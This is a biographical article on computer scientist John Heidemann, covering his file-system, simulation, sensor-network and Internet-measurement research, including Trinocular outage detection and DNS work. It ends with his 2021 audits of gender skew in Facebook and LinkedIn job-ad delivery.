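# John Heidemann: Internet measurement and audits of ad-delivery algorithms

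## Education, career at ISI and early research

John Heidemann is a computer scientist at the Information Sciences Institute (ISI), a research institute of the University of Southern California (USC) in Marina del Rey. Heidemann's main field is Internet measurement, the study of the Internet by observing its traffic or sending test messages and recording the replies. Much of this work deals with IP addresses, the numbers used to locate machines on the network, and with the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into IP addresses.

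Since 2021 Heidemann's name has also come up in debates about algorithmic discrimination because of a series of algorithm audits of Facebook and LinkedIn. He wrote them with Basileal Imana, then a PhD student, and Aleksandra Korolova, who advised Imana jointly with him. An algorithm audit tests how an automated system behaves in practice, and the three worked as outsiders who could see only what went into the platform and what came out. The audits rely on a distinction between ad targeting, the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad, and ad delivery, the platform's automated choice of which people in that audience do see it. Even if an employer targets women and men alike, the platform can still show the job ad mostly to men.

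The bibliographic profile *John S. Heidemann* lists at least 171 papers between 1990 and 2024. Most are about networks, and the ad-delivery audits are a small part of the total. The earliest papers are about how an operating system stores files.

### Stackable file systems and Ficus

Heidemann earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Nebraska-Lincoln in 1989 and a PhD in computer science from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1995, according to the USC/ISI staff profile *John Heidemann*. Heidemann recalls spending several years before graduate school at MicroImages, then still a research project at Nebraska, on the website of the ANT Lab (Analysis of Network Traffic), the group Heidemann leads at ISI. Heidemann's UCLA master's thesis, *Stackable Layers* (1991), and doctorate under Gerald Popek addressed the same problem.

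A file system is the part of an operating system that stores data on a disk and retrieves it by name. In the early 1990s, researchers knew of many improvements to file systems, but few reached users. In *File-System Development with Stackable Layers* (1994), Heidemann and Popek blamed the way developers had to build them. A developer who wanted to add encryption, for example, could modify an existing file system, but this meant obtaining its source code, understanding all of it, and repeating the work for every other platform. The developer could instead write a new file system behind the standard interface through which the operating system calls its file systems. Sun's version of that interface fixed the list of permitted operations before the kernel, the core of the operating system, was compiled, so adding a service that needed a new operation meant changing every other file system.

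Stacking puts each service in its own layer, with the same interface above and below, so that any layer can plug into any other. For example, an encryption layer can sit on top of an ordinary disk file system. It encrypts data when a program writes to a file, decrypts data when a program reads, and passes directory requests down unchanged. Neither the program nor the disk file system has to change, and a developer can write the layer without the source code of either.

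The harder problem arises when a developer adds a new operation, because the layers that other people wrote earlier have no code for it. In the UCLA design, the kernel built its list of operations at startup from those that each installed file system supported, instead of using a list fixed in advance. Every call also carried a description of its own arguments, so a single general routine in each layer could forward an unfamiliar operation to the layer below.

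Forwarding takes time, and file systems are in constant use, so Heidemann and Popek measured the overhead. They stacked up to six layers that only forwarded requests, the worst case because each layer adds overhead but no function. On a general benchmark, elapsed time grew by about 0.3% per layer. When they copied and deleted large directory trees and counted only time spent inside the kernel, the increase was about 2% per layer.

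The evidence that stacking made development easier is weaker. Five groups of one or two graduate students, some with no experience of kernel programming, each built a working prototype, including layers for encryption, compression and keeping old versions of files. By their own estimates the work took 40 to 60 person-hours, but no comparison group tried the same work the old way. Counts of lines of code are more reliable but narrower evidence. A layer that only passes requests through took 578 lines in one version of UNIX, compared with 1,046 for its counterpart under the older interface. In a second version the gap was much smaller, 632 lines compared with 743.

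The full-scale trial was Ficus, a replicated file system that keeps copies of the same files on several machines so that people can go on working when one copy is out of reach. The UCLA group split it into two cooperating layers. A logical layer near the user presents the copies as a single file and keeps track of them, and a physical layer near each disk manages one copy. The two layers communicate directly if the copy is on the same machine. If it is elsewhere, a transport layer between them carries the requests over the network. The group built this transport layer by adapting NFS, Sun's existing system for reaching files on another machine, to also forward the new operations that replication needed. Ficus had about 12,000 lines of code, more than the production file systems of the day, and its developers used it for their daily work.

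Layers that share an interface will always connect, even when the combination doesn't make sense. For instance, a compression layer over the standard UNIX file system handles files with more than one name poorly, because that file system bundles naming and storage together. Also, if two layers each keep a copy of the same piece of a file in memory and both change it, one of the changes can be lost. The UCLA group ran into consistency problems of this kind, and Heidemann's dissertation, *Stackable Design of File Systems* (1995), includes a protocol that keeps the layers' copies consistent.

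### The web and the ns simulator

Heidemann joined ISI in 1995 and continued his work on file-system stacking for two years in a project with Clifford Neuman. He moved into networking through a second project, with Joe Touch and others, which ran until 1998. It dealt with web performance, specifically caching (keeping copies of web pages where readers can get them faster) and the transport protocols that carry pages across the network.

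Heidemann next worked on network simulation, starting in 1997, in a project with Deborah Estrin, Polly Huang and others. He led development of their simulator, ns, from 2000 to 2004, according to *USC ISI Researchers Honored for Contributions to Networking Simulator* (Jones, 2020). Researchers use ns to try out a network design in software before they build anything. SIGCOMM, the data-communications group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), describes it as a packet-level, discrete-event simulator. The program follows individual packets (the small units in which networks carry data) and keeps a list of coming events in order of time, such as a packet reaching a router or a timer running out. It takes the earliest event, moves the clock forward to it, works out its effects and adds any resulting events to the list. Researchers can then test a protocol on one machine instead of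 hundreds, and can stop the simulation, change a setting and run it again.

ns had many authors. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory wrote the first version between 1995 and 1997. The second, ns-2, was an early open-source project that ISI, the Berkeley laboratory, UC Berkeley and Xerox PARC led between 1997 and 2004, and SIGCOMM names Heidemann as one of sixteen leading contributors of code. Another group of institutions largely rewrote it as ns-3, which is still in use. Heidemann's guess, quoted by Jones, is that more than 100 doctoral theses relied on some version.

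A network simulation is realistic only if the traffic in it is realistic. One of Heidemann's projects from the ns years studied how to produce representative traffic models quickly from network measurements. The project ran from 2000 to 2004 and was an early sign of his later shift from simulating the Internet to observing it.

### Sensor networks and S-MAC

Over the same period Heidemann worked on sensor networks, in which many small battery-powered devices take measurements and share them by radio. From 2000 to 2013 he led an ISI laboratory for sensor-network experiments. The applications ranged from counting vehicles on roads to monitoring oilfields for Chevron. He also worked extensively on underwater networks.

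Ye, Heidemann and Estrin (2002) designed and tested S-MAC in *An Energy-Efficient MAC protocol for Wireless Sensor Networks*. Ye and Heidemann (2003), in *Medium Access Control in Wireless Sensor Networks*, explain that medium access control (MAC) governs how sensors get access to a radio channel they share with their neighbors. If two neighbors transmit at once, their signals collide and both have to try again. Conventional protocols such as 802.11, the Wi-Fi standard, avoid collisions well enough, but they keep the radio on constantly in case a message arrives.

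Keeping the radio on to listen is mostly wasteful in a sensor network, where nothing happens for long stretches and replacing batteries is often impractical. The radio in the 2002 experiments drew 13.5 milliwatts whether it was receiving a message or listening to silence, but only 15 microwatts, 900 times less, when asleep. Turning the radio off most of the time saves energy, but a device can't receive anything while its radio is off, so S-MAC arranges for neighbors to be awake at the same time.

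1. A device that has just started listens for a while. If it hears no schedule from a neighbor, it picks a time to go to sleep and broadcasts it. If it does hear one, it adopts that schedule and repeats it for others to hear.
2. A device on the border between two groups with different schedules follows both. It can talk to everyone, at the price of less sleep.
3. Clocks drift, so the devices rebroadcast their schedules from time to time, every 13 seconds in the experiments.
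4. When the neighbors wake, a device with data to send first transmits a short request, and the receiver answers with a short permission. Both messages give the length of the coming exchange. Any other device that hears either one goes back to sleep until the exchange is over, which saves it from receiving data meant for somebody else.
5. The sender splits a long message into fragments and sends them in one burst under a single permission.

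The price is delay, because a sender must wait for the receiver to wake. If data turn up at a random moment in the cycle, the average wait is half a cycle:

average added delay = (listening time + sleeping time) / 2

The energy saving, relative to a radio that always listens, is the sleeping share of the cycle:

energy saved = sleeping time / (listening time + sleeping time)

In the experiments, the devices listened for 0.3 seconds and slept for 1 second. The formulas give a saving of about 77% and an average wait of 0.65 seconds. Raising the saving to 90% with the same listening time would lengthen the cycle to 3 seconds and the wait to 1.5 seconds. The delay can also build up at each hop as a message travels from device to device. This may not matter much for a network that monitors rare events, but an application that needs a quick answer strictly limits how long the radios can sleep.

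Ye and colleagues tested S-MAC on five devices slightly larger than a quarter: two sources, two destinations, and a relay that carried all the traffic between them. Each source produced a message every 1 to 10 seconds, depending on the test. The sources used two to six times as much energy with a simplified version of 802.11 as with S-MAC. When messages came less than 4 seconds apart, the radios were rarely idle, and S-MAC saved energy mainly because devices slept through their neighbors' transmissions and sent long messages efficiently. When traffic was light, the savings came mainly from the shared sleep schedule.

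The relay did less well. It still used less energy than 802.11 in light traffic, but slightly more in heavy traffic, because it took part in every transmission and also spent energy on schedule broadcasts. This matters in a real deployment, where the busiest relay may well run out of power first. The figures cover only the radio. Ye and colleagues timed how long each radio spent sending, listening and sleeping, then multiplied by the power ratings on the manufacturer's data sheet. The processor stayed on throughout, so a sixfold saving in radio energy would not have made the batteries last six times as long. In a fuller version of the paper, *Medium Access Control with Coordinated, Adaptive Sleeping for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2004), Ye, Heidemann and Estrin also measured how energy trades off against delay and the amount of data the network can carry.

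### Current posts and honors

Heidemann is now a principal scientist at ISI, chief scientist of its Networking and Cybersecurity Division, and a research professor in USC's computer science department. Heidemann's main research subject has shifted from sensors to Internet measurement, and some of this work directly serves regulators. Since 2025 Heidemann has worked for the California Public Utilities Commission on a project evaluating the status of the consent decree from the merger of the phone companies T-Mobile and Sprint.

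Heidemann is a senior member of the ACM and became a fellow of the IEEE in 2014 "for contributions to sensor networks, internet measurement and simulation" (IEEE, 2014). In 2020 SIGCOMM gave its Networking Systems Award to the ns family of simulators, and Heidemann shares the award with the other developers of all three versions. Heidemann has also co-chaired the program committees of two ACM conferences, SenSys (on sensor networks) in 2006 and SIGCOMM in 2019, and was general co-chair of the ACM Internet Measurement Conference in 2016.

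The paper awards are more recent, and several are for work on the DNS. In 2017 the Passive and Active Measurement conference gave its best-paper award to Ricardo de O. Schmidt, Heidemann and Jan Harm Kuipers, as recorded in CSIRO's *Best Paper Awards*. They studied anycast, in which many sites serve one Internet address and routing determines which site each user reaches. DNS operators had been adding sites to cut delay. According to USC Viterbi's *John Heidemann and Student Win Best Paper* (2017), the three researchers found that about 12 sites are enough if they are well spread geographically and well connected to neighboring networks.

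"Old but Gold" (2022) won the same conference's award that year for its work on using TCP, one of the Internet's basic transport protocols, to monitor anycast DNS services while they run. The ANT Lab credits the paper to Giovane Moura, Heidemann, Wes Hardaker, Pithayuth Charnsethikul, Jeroen Bulten, João Ceron and Cristian Hesselman. The lab also reports that a paper on a system for processing large streams of data, which Abdul Qadeer and Heidemann had tested on DNS traffic, won a special paper award at an IEEE cloud-computing conference in 2021.

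In January 2023 the COMSNETS conference gave its best-paper award to ASM Rizvi, Jelena Mirkovic, Heidemann, Hardaker and Robert Story. According to Anderson (2023), in *ISI Researchers Win Best Paper Award at IEEE COMSNETS 2023*, their paper presents a system of layered defenses to protect the DNS root servers, the top level of the naming system, from attackers who try to swamp them with traffic from many machines at once.

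## Measuring the Internet from outside

Anyone who wants to know how many Internet addresses are in use, or which networks are down right now, has to measure, because no central office keeps a list of the computers on the Internet and nobody has to report every failure. Heidemann's main tool is active probing, which means sending small test messages to addresses and inferring their state from the replies or lack of them. The networks being probed don't have to cooperate. But when a machine doesn't answer, it may be off, its network may have failed, or a firewall may have discarded the message. Much of Heidemann's measurement research is about telling these cases apart.

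### The ANT Lab

Most of this research comes out of the ANT Lab, whose members work in several USC departments and at the University of Memphis. The lab's funders have included the National Science Foundation, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the military research agency DARPA, and companies such as Cisco and Verisign, according to ANT Lab's *about ANT*. DHS supported one of the lab's data-sharing projects through two contracts from 2004 to 2017, according to ANT Lab's *LACREND*.

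The ANT Lab shares its probing results with other researchers, along with DNS data and anonymized headers from real network traffic. Its widely used hitlists give the address most likely to answer a test message in each block of 256 neighboring addresses, which saves other research groups many wasted probes when they map the Internet's routes. *Evaluating Externally Visible Outages* (Alwabel, Healy and colleagues, 2015) compared the lab's outage data with outages that Internet phone companies had reported privately, mainly to see whether outside measurements could complement the existing reports. Three of the paper's six authors worked at the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator.

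### A census of IPv4

IPv4, the older of the two address systems now in use, has about 4.3 billion possible addresses. In the mid-2000s, unallocated addresses were running low, and nobody knew how many of the allocated ones were used by a machine. In *Census and Survey of the Visible Internet (extended)* (2008), Heidemann, Pradkin and colleagues tried to contact every allocated address. The only earlier census that Heidemann knew of dated from 1982, when the Internet had 315 allocated addresses, according to USC Viterbi.

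A census sends one ping, a short message requesting a reply, to every allocated public address and waits five seconds for an answer. It skips addresses ending in 0 or 255, which networks often leave unused or reserve for broadcasts. At 1,000 pings a second, one computer could ping all 4.3 billion possible addresses in about 49 days, and the censuses of 2006 and 2007 took between 24 and 62 days. The computer pings the addresses in a scrambled order so that no network gets a burst that looks like an attack, and so that a failure near the computer doesn't spoil the results for one whole range of addresses. The team also tried a census using TCP instead of pings, but it drew thirty times as many abuse complaints.

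A census pings each address only once, so it can't distinguish a server that runs all year from a laptop that happened to be on. To tell them apart, the team used surveys, which cover only about 1% of the allocated space, some 24,000 blocks of 256 addresses, but ping every address in them every 11 minutes for a week or so. The team picked 11 minutes because human schedules tend to run in multiples of 10, 30 or 60 minutes, and pinging at the same intervals could keep catching machines at the same point in their cycle.

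The number of addresses that replied rose from 51 million in the June 2003 census to 112 million in the May 2007 census, but visible machines still occupied only about 3.6% of allocated addresses. A quarter of the blocks with any replies were less than 5% full, and only 9% were more than half full. In the surveys, half of the addresses that replied stayed occupied for 81 minutes or less at a stretch.

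These counts are too low, mainly because of firewalls. To measure the shortfall, the team compared three methods on USC's own 81,664 addresses: pings, TCP probes, and monitoring nearly all traffic between the university and its commercial network providers. Together the methods found 27,586 active addresses. TCP probes found 54% of these and pings 62%. On these figures, correcting a ping count means multiplying it by about 1.6. A second estimate, which also drew on a random sample of a million addresses across the Internet, gave a factor of 1.86.

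Both factors are based on data from a single university, and universities may well block less traffic than companies do. But only a far larger correction would change the main conclusion, that at any given moment the great majority of allocated addresses had no machine answering at them. Multiplying by 1.86 raises occupancy only to about 7%. The number of computers is much harder to estimate, because a household or office can put many machines behind one public address, and a single router can have several addresses.

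### Trinocular

The censuses also built up a record of which addresses tend to reply, which made it possible to monitor outages with few probes. *Trinocular* (Quan, Heidemann and Pradkin, 2013) describes a system that checks millions of address blocks every 11 minutes. The name refers to the three states it assigns to a block: up, down or uncertain.

Earlier systems often tested one address and assumed the result held for a whole route, which may cover many blocks. Quan and colleagues found that this assumption is often wrong, because 78% of the outages they observed affected only part of a route. Trinocular tests each block separately. Pinging all 256 addresses in a block every time is still impractical, so it has to get as much information as possible from a few pings.

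For this it needs to know which addresses in each block have ever replied, based on 16 censuses over about three years. It also needs the block's availability, A, which is the chance that one of those addresses replies when the block is up. A single missing reply suggests an outage if A is 0.99, but if A is 0.3, most probes will get no reply even when the block is up.

Trinocular keeps a running belief, B, which is the probability that the block is up. After each ping it updates B with Bayes' rule:

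new B = P(result if up) × B / [P(result if up) × B + P(result if down) × (1 − B)]

The result is either a reply or silence. If the block is up, the probability of a reply is A and the probability of silence is 1 − A.

As an illustration, suppose that B is 0.90, that A is 0.5, and that a dead block never replies. One silence gives

new B = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.10) ≈ 0.82

A second unanswered probe lowers the belief to about 0.69, and each further one halves the odds that the block is up. Trinocular declares a block down once the belief falls below 0.1, which takes seven unanswered probes in a row.

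In the real model, a dead block has about a 0.4% chance of replying, because a router sometimes stays on when everything behind it has failed. A reply is still far stronger evidence than a silence. In the example, one reply after the second silence would raise the belief from 0.69 to 0.99, the highest value Trinocular allows.

The belief also determines how many pings Trinocular sends. Every 11 minutes it starts a new round by pinging one address in each block. If the reply leaves the belief firmly above 0.9, it sends no more pings to that block until the next round. If there is no reply and the belief becomes uncertain or moves in that direction, Trinocular pings another address in the block as soon as the last ping times out, usually after three seconds. It stops once the belief settles above 0.9 or below 0.1. After 15 pings without a clear answer, it marks the block as uncertain and waits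 for the next round.

When a sparsely used block comes back from an outage, the first few pings may all go to vacant addresses, making the block seem to be still down. The chance of k misses in a row is (1 − A)^k, and Trinocular sends enough pings to keep this to about 20%. That takes three pings when A is 0.5 and 15 when A is 0.1.

In total, the system sends the average block fewer than 20 pings an hour, less than 0.7% of the unsolicited traffic that any public block receives anyway. One ordinary computer could track 3.4 million blocks, about a quarter of those with a public route in 2012. The rest either never replied, had fewer than 15 addresses that had ever replied, or replied too rarely to be worth tracking. The system has run continuously since October 2014, and APNIC's *Improving coverage of Internet outage detection* (2020) reported that it covered about 4 million blocks.

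#### How accurate is it?

Quan and colleagues tested Trinocular on four blocks at their own university, which they took offline at random moments for up to 40 minutes. Probing from Los Angeles, Colorado and Japan, Trinocular caught every outage that lasted at least one 11-minute round. It missed many of the shorter ones, and its estimates of duration were off by up to five and a half minutes either way. These blocks were easy to test, though, because every address always replied. Further experiments gave similar results as long as A was above about 0.3. Below that, Trinocular may not reach a conclusion.

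The more serious problem is false alarms. If many of a block's users leave, the stored value of A becomes too high, so Trinocular gives too much weight to unanswered probes and reports an outage that never happened. The 2013 system didn't update A while it ran, so the researchers had to find and discard these blocks afterwards. Some networks also go quiet every night because people turn their machines off, and Trinocular counts this as an outage.

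Baltra and Heidemann (2019), in *Improving the Optics of Active Outage Detection (extended)*, confirmed that active probing detects outages accurately in most of the Internet but not in sparsely occupied blocks. Their remedy, Full Block Scanning, gathers more information about a sparse block before reporting an outage. This does not help with networks that discard all pings, so Enayet and Heidemann (2024), in *Durbin*, used passive analysis, which looks for interruptions in traffic that networks are already sending. Passive methods can detect outages behind firewalls, but they are usually less precise about where or when an outage occurred.

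Trouble on a single observer's own network path can also look like an outage at the far end. Over two days in February 2013, each of the three sites alone measured blocks as down between 0.74% and 0.92% of the time, but all three measured a block as down only 0.15% of the time. So roughly four out of five outages reported from one site were not global, which is a good reason to distrust any outage figure from a single location. Trinocular now merges results from several observers.

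These errors matter less for a large event, when researchers measure how far outages rise above their usual level. Quan and colleagues applied Trinocular's inference method to survey data from the weeks around Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Before the storm, about 0.36% of the American blocks in the sample were down. In the 24 hours after landfall, 1.27% were down, with large increases in New York and New Jersey, and the rate took four days to return to normal. The researchers attributed the long outages to power cuts in people's homes, which seems likely, but pings alone can't establish the cause.

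### Anycast and the DNS root

A working network is of little use if the DNS fails, which makes the DNS root servers an obvious target for attackers. One defense is anycast, in which several sites share an address, so routing splits an attack from machines around the world among them.

The split is rarely even, however, and some sites are much smaller than others. When an attack overloads a site, its operator can keep it running, so the users routed there get poor service but the attack traffic stays at that site. The operator can also withdraw the site's routes, which moves its users elsewhere, but the attack traffic moves with them and may overload the next site. The better choice depends on how much spare capacity the other sites have, which the operator may not know during an attack.

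Giovane Moura, Ricardo de O. Schmidt, Heidemann, Wouter de Vries, Moritz Müller, Lan Wei and Cristian Hesselman studied how anycast performed during an attack on the root servers in November 2015. The ANT Lab lists their paper, *Anycast vs. DDoS* (2016), among the results of its DHS-funded data project. The lab also offers researchers a dataset from November 30, 2015, recorded at B-Root, the root server that ISI runs.

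Heidemann's DNS work has also led to an Internet standard. Ordinary DNS queries are unencrypted, so anyone along the way can read which site a person is about to visit. In 2015 Liang Zhu, Zi Hu, Heidemann, Duane Wessels, Allison Mankin and Nikita Somaiya published *Connection-Oriented DNS to Improve Privacy and Security*. In 2016 five of the six, with Paul Hoffman in place of Somaiya, wrote RFC 7858, which specifies how to send DNS queries over TLS, the encryption that also protects web pages. This encryption hides the query from eavesdroppers between the user and the DNS server, but the server's operator can still read it.

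### Partial reachability and other current work

In 2013, Trinocular's three sites got conflicting results 1.84% of the time on whether a block was up, far more often than they all found it down. In recent work, Heidemann has studied such conflicts in their own right instead of treating them as a nuisance in outage detection. Baltra, Saluja and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Partial Reachability in the Internet Core*, argue that a network is often reachable from some places but not from others, sometimes for years.

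One example is a dispute between two large network companies, Hurricane Electric and Cogent, which refuse to exchange traffic directly over IPv6, the newer address system. Their customers couldn't reach each other over IPv6 in 2009 and still couldn't in 2025. Both groups of customers are plainly on the Internet, so the dispute raises the question of what being "on the Internet" means.

Baltra and colleagues define the Internet core by majority. It consists of the active public addresses that can connect, in both directions, with more than half of all the public addresses linked to one another directly or through others. There can be only one such core, because any two majorities overlap. No authority has to certify it, and no country can claim it alone. The United States has about 21% of active IPv4 addresses and China about 17%, so if either cut itself off, the rest would still be the Internet.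 If the core broke into pieces and none had a majority, there would no longer be an Internet core by this definition.

The definition distinguishes two connectivity problems from an ordinary outage. An island is a group of machines that can reach one another but not the core, such as an office whose only outside line has failed. A peninsula can reach part of the core but not all of it. To find peninsulas, the researchers look for blocks that some of Trinocular's six observers can reach and others can't within the same 11-minute window. Islands are harder to find because they look just like outages from outside. The method can detect an island only if an observer is on it and can't reach most of the Internet, so it is certain to miss many.

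The researchers checked their peninsulas against three weeks of data from October 2017 from Ark, a separate measurement system with 171 observers. They detected 184 of the 196 peninsulas that they could confirm with Ark, or 94%. They also reported peninsulas in 251 cases where every Ark probe got through. If all 251 were errors, only 42% of the reported peninsulas were real. But in most of these cases, five of the six Trinocular observers could reach the block, which suggests a fault near the sixth. Excluding those cases raises the figure to 82%. Ark is an imperfect check because it probes each block only about once a day.

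In the same data, peninsulas were visible about 0.075% of the time. Baltra and colleagues estimate that they are at least as common as outages, though "about as common" is probably safer given the uncertainty about false reports. A small share of long-lasting events, 7%, accounts for 90% of the time lost.

The practical benefit is clearer in DNSmon, a public service that monitors the root servers from thousands of places. It had long shown 5–8% of queries going unanswered, a high rate for such critical machines. Most of these failures came from observers that were themselves on islands or peninsulas. Such failures were 5 times as large as the signals operators care about in IPv4, and 9.7 times as large in IPv6. One root-server operator already uses the corrected results.

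IPv6 poses a more basic problem for Heidemann's methods because it has too many addresses for anyone to ping them all. That rules out a census like the one in 2008 and leaves Trinocular without a ready list of addresses to test. In 2025 Sulyab Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann published *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption*, which, as the title suggests, treats adoption as a matter of degree. The same year Heidemann began BRIPOD, an NSF-supported project with the network organization Merit to collect and share new kinds of IPv6 data.

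Heidemann's project for California's utilities regulator also dates from 2025. It stems from the merger of T-Mobile and Sprint, which the companies announced in 2018 and completed in April 2020. The ANT Lab gives 2018 as the year of the merger.

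## How joint supervision led to the 2021 audit of job ads

Heidemann's work on privacy led him to ad audits. Records of network traffic are useful to other researchers but can reveal what people do online, and he worked on that problem for years before writing about advertising.

### Privacy in network data

AOL and Netflix had both released supposedly anonymous data that exposed some of their customers. With such cases in mind, Heidemann (2014) urged researchers to stop treating every dataset as either private or public and to look for arrangements in between. He made this argument in *Sharing Network Data*, a keynote at the Passive and Active Measurement conference.

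One such arrangement is to answer questions about data without handing the data over. Fisk, Ardi, Heidemann and colleagues recommended this in *Privacy Principles for Sharing Cyber Security Data* (2015) for organizations that want to share information about computer attacks. One network operator might ask another whether anyone had looked up a suspicious domain, and get a yes or no instead of a log of everybody's lookups. The paper also warned that technical methods alone can't guarantee privacy, so people still have to weigh the risks of sharing, and that refusing to share anything has drawbacks too.

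Imana finished a computer science degree at Trinity College in Connecticut in 2017 and then began a PhD at USC, jointly advised by Korolova and Heidemann. The three were working on DNS privacy well before the audit. A computer usually sends its DNS queries to a recursive resolver, a server that looks up names for many users and stores the answers. The servers that the resolver contacts receive its address, not the users', so researchers had largely assumed that data collected at those servers posed little risk.

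In *Enumerating Privacy Leaks in DNS Data Collected above the Recursive*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann checked this assumption on about 1.1 million queries that reached B-Root, ISI's root server, in April 2017. About 3.9% of the queries contained an IPv4 address in the name, though most of these were routine lookups that reveal little about individuals. Another 1.2% were for websites in sensitive categories such as health or religion. Imana presented the paper in February 2018, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *New paper and talk* (2018).

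A second DNS paper came out in July 2021, three months after the audit. Organizations that share DNS data often scramble the last part of each IP address, which hides the individual machine. In *Institutional Privacy Risks in Sharing DNS Data*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) showed that scrambling doesn't hide a large institution with its own network, because the rest of the address still identifies the owner. In one week of B-Root data, they found a lookup of the mail server of Palantir, a data-analysis company, from an address at the US Department of Justice. For ethical reasons, they named only relationships that were already public. A lookup doesn't prove that anyone sent an email, since malware can also cause lookups.

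Imana says the move from this work to audits began with Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, about automated decisions in public services. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Q&A with Siegel Research Fellow at Princeton’s Center for Information Technology Policy*, Imana adds that the "adversarial thinking" in auditing suited an existing interest in security and privacy.

Heidemann's motive can only be inferred. The most likely reason is that Heidemann was already advising Imana when Imana became interested in algorithms. Heidemann may also have seen the audit as a continuation of earlier work, because Heidemann's website lists it under "Network observation, privacy, and data sharing" with the keynote, the 2015 principles and the 2021 DNS paper. Four National Science Foundation grants supported both the DNS paper and the audit.

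### What Korolova had found in 2019

Korolova had direct experience of advertising systems, having published in 2011 a study of privacy violations through targeted ads. The immediate model for the audit was a 2019 study of Facebook that Korolova wrote with Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski, Miranda Bogen, Alan Mislove and Aaron Rieke.

Until then, most research and journalism on discrimination in online ads had been about targeting. ProPublica showed in 2016 that advertisers could exclude people from housing ads by "ethnic affinity", and Facebook later restricted such options. The 2019 study was about delivery instead. Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an ad, it holds an automated auction that takes into account advertisers' bids and Facebook's prediction of how relevant each ad is to that user.

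Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on ads to test whether this process skews who sees them. They found two separate causes of skew. The first is competition between advertisers. When they ran the same ad to the same target audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the share of men among those who saw it fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. This fits an earlier hypothesis that women cost more to reach, so low-budget campaigns lose the auctions for them.

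The second cause is the ad's content, especially its picture. With the same budget and target audience, a bodybuilding ad was shown to a group that was more than 75% men, and a cosmetics ad to one that was more than 90% women. The researchers then made the pictures over 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the ads differently, so its software was probably classifying the pictures and predicting who would be interested before any user had reacted.

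Real job ads with identical targeting showed the same pattern. In the most extreme case, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an 85% female audience, and ads for taxi company jobs reached a 75% Black audience.

These results left Facebook with a possible defense. Lumber and supermarket jobs require different skills and experience. If more of the qualified people in the audience for a lumber ad are men, an algorithm that selects for qualifications will show the ad to more men.

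### Controlling for qualifications

That defense matters because of Title VII, the part of US civil rights law that covers employment. Title VII prohibits job ads that show a preference for one sex or race, but makes an exception for a *bona fide* occupational qualification, something necessary to do the job. Korolova wanted to return to the subject because discrimination is harder to prove for jobs than for housing, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs*.

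In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann compared ads for two jobs that require similar qualifications, at companies whose workforces differ in gender makeup. If an algorithm considers only qualifications, women should make up about the same share of each ad's audience. If it has learned from past behavior that women are more likely to click on ads from one of the companies, the shares should differ.

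The auditors chose three pairs:

- **Delivery drivers:** Domino's, where 98% of drivers are men, and Instacart, where more than half are women.
- **Software engineers:** Nvidia, where women make up 19% of all employees, and Netflix, where they make up 35% of employees in technical jobs.
- **Sales associates:** Leith Automotive, a car dealership, and Reeds Jewelers. The auditors had no figures for these two companies and used national ones, which show women in 17.9% of sales jobs at car dealerships and 62% at jewelry stores.

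Some of this workforce evidence is rough. The Domino's figure, for example, comes from a pay report by its British business, while the advertised job was in North Carolina. This matters little because the audit uses the figures only to predict which ad will reach more women. The assumption that paired jobs require equal qualifications matters much more, and it is more plausible for some pairs than for others. Sapiezynski, who took no part in the 2021 audit, told MIT Technology Review that selling cars and selling jewelry might arguably require different qualifications, but that the differences between delivering pizza and delivering groceries are negligible.

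Running both ads at the same time to the same audience controls for most other explanations. For instance, more men than women may be online that day, or rival advertisers may be bidding more for women. The auditors can't see either, but both ads face the same conditions, so neither factor should create a difference between them.

### Using location to infer gender

Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw an ad. LinkedIn does not, so the auditors inferred gender from the counties where LinkedIn reported that people saw the ad. Ali and colleagues had used a similar method to infer race on Facebook.

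North Carolina's public voter records list each voter's name, county and gender. The auditors divided the state's counties in half and built an audience from the men in one half and the women in the other. If LinkedIn reported that someone in the first half had seen the ad, the auditors counted that person as a man. For some audiences, they took women from the first half and men from the second.

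Each audience had between about 790,000 and 955,000 names, with roughly equal numbers of men and women, and LinkedIn matched about 12% of them to accounts. The auditors gave LinkedIn only first and last names, so it probably matched some voters to other people with the same name. A namesake in the wrong half of the state would count as the wrong gender. Such mistakes would affect both ads about equally and tend to hide a skew rather than create one.

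Missing locations are a bigger problem. LinkedIn withholds a county when two or fewer people there saw the ad, which left 31% to 44% of impressions (showings of an ad) without a usable location in the runs with published counts. Imana and colleagues argue that the missing data don't significantly distort their conclusions, assuming that gender is evenly distributed across counties. The losses should also be similar for both ads in a pair, because the ads share an audience. But the losses shrink the samples, which makes a small skew harder to detect.

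### The runs and the statistical test

The auditors ran all the ads in February 2021 and budgeted $50 for each. They tested each pair three times per platform, generally with a different audience each time so that responses to earlier runs wouldn't affect who saw the ads. Every ad linked to a real vacancy and used text and pictures that the auditors considered gender-neutral, such as a company logo.

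They first chose the "conversion" objective, which asks the platform to find people likely to act on the ad, for instance by applying. Most employers would probably choose this too. To decide whether a difference between two ads was larger than chance would explain, they used a Z-test:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women among each ad's impressions, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of impressions, and s is the share of women for both ads combined. The top of the fraction is the observed gap, and the bottom is the typical gap that chance alone would produce. If Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the result is statistically significant at the 95% level.

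In one LinkedIn run, the Domino's ad had 474 impressions with a known gender, 233 of them from women. The Instacart ad had 426, with 232 from women. The shares are 49.2% and 54.5%, a gap of 5.3 percentage points in the direction the auditors had predicted, and the combined share is 51.7%:

Z = (0.492 − 0.545) / √[0.517 × 0.483 × (1/474 + 1/426)] ≈ −1.59

Since this is closer to zero than −1.96, the run doesn't count as evidence of skew. With samples of this size, the gap would have to reach about 6.5 points to be significant, so the test could easily miss a real skew of 4 or 5 points.

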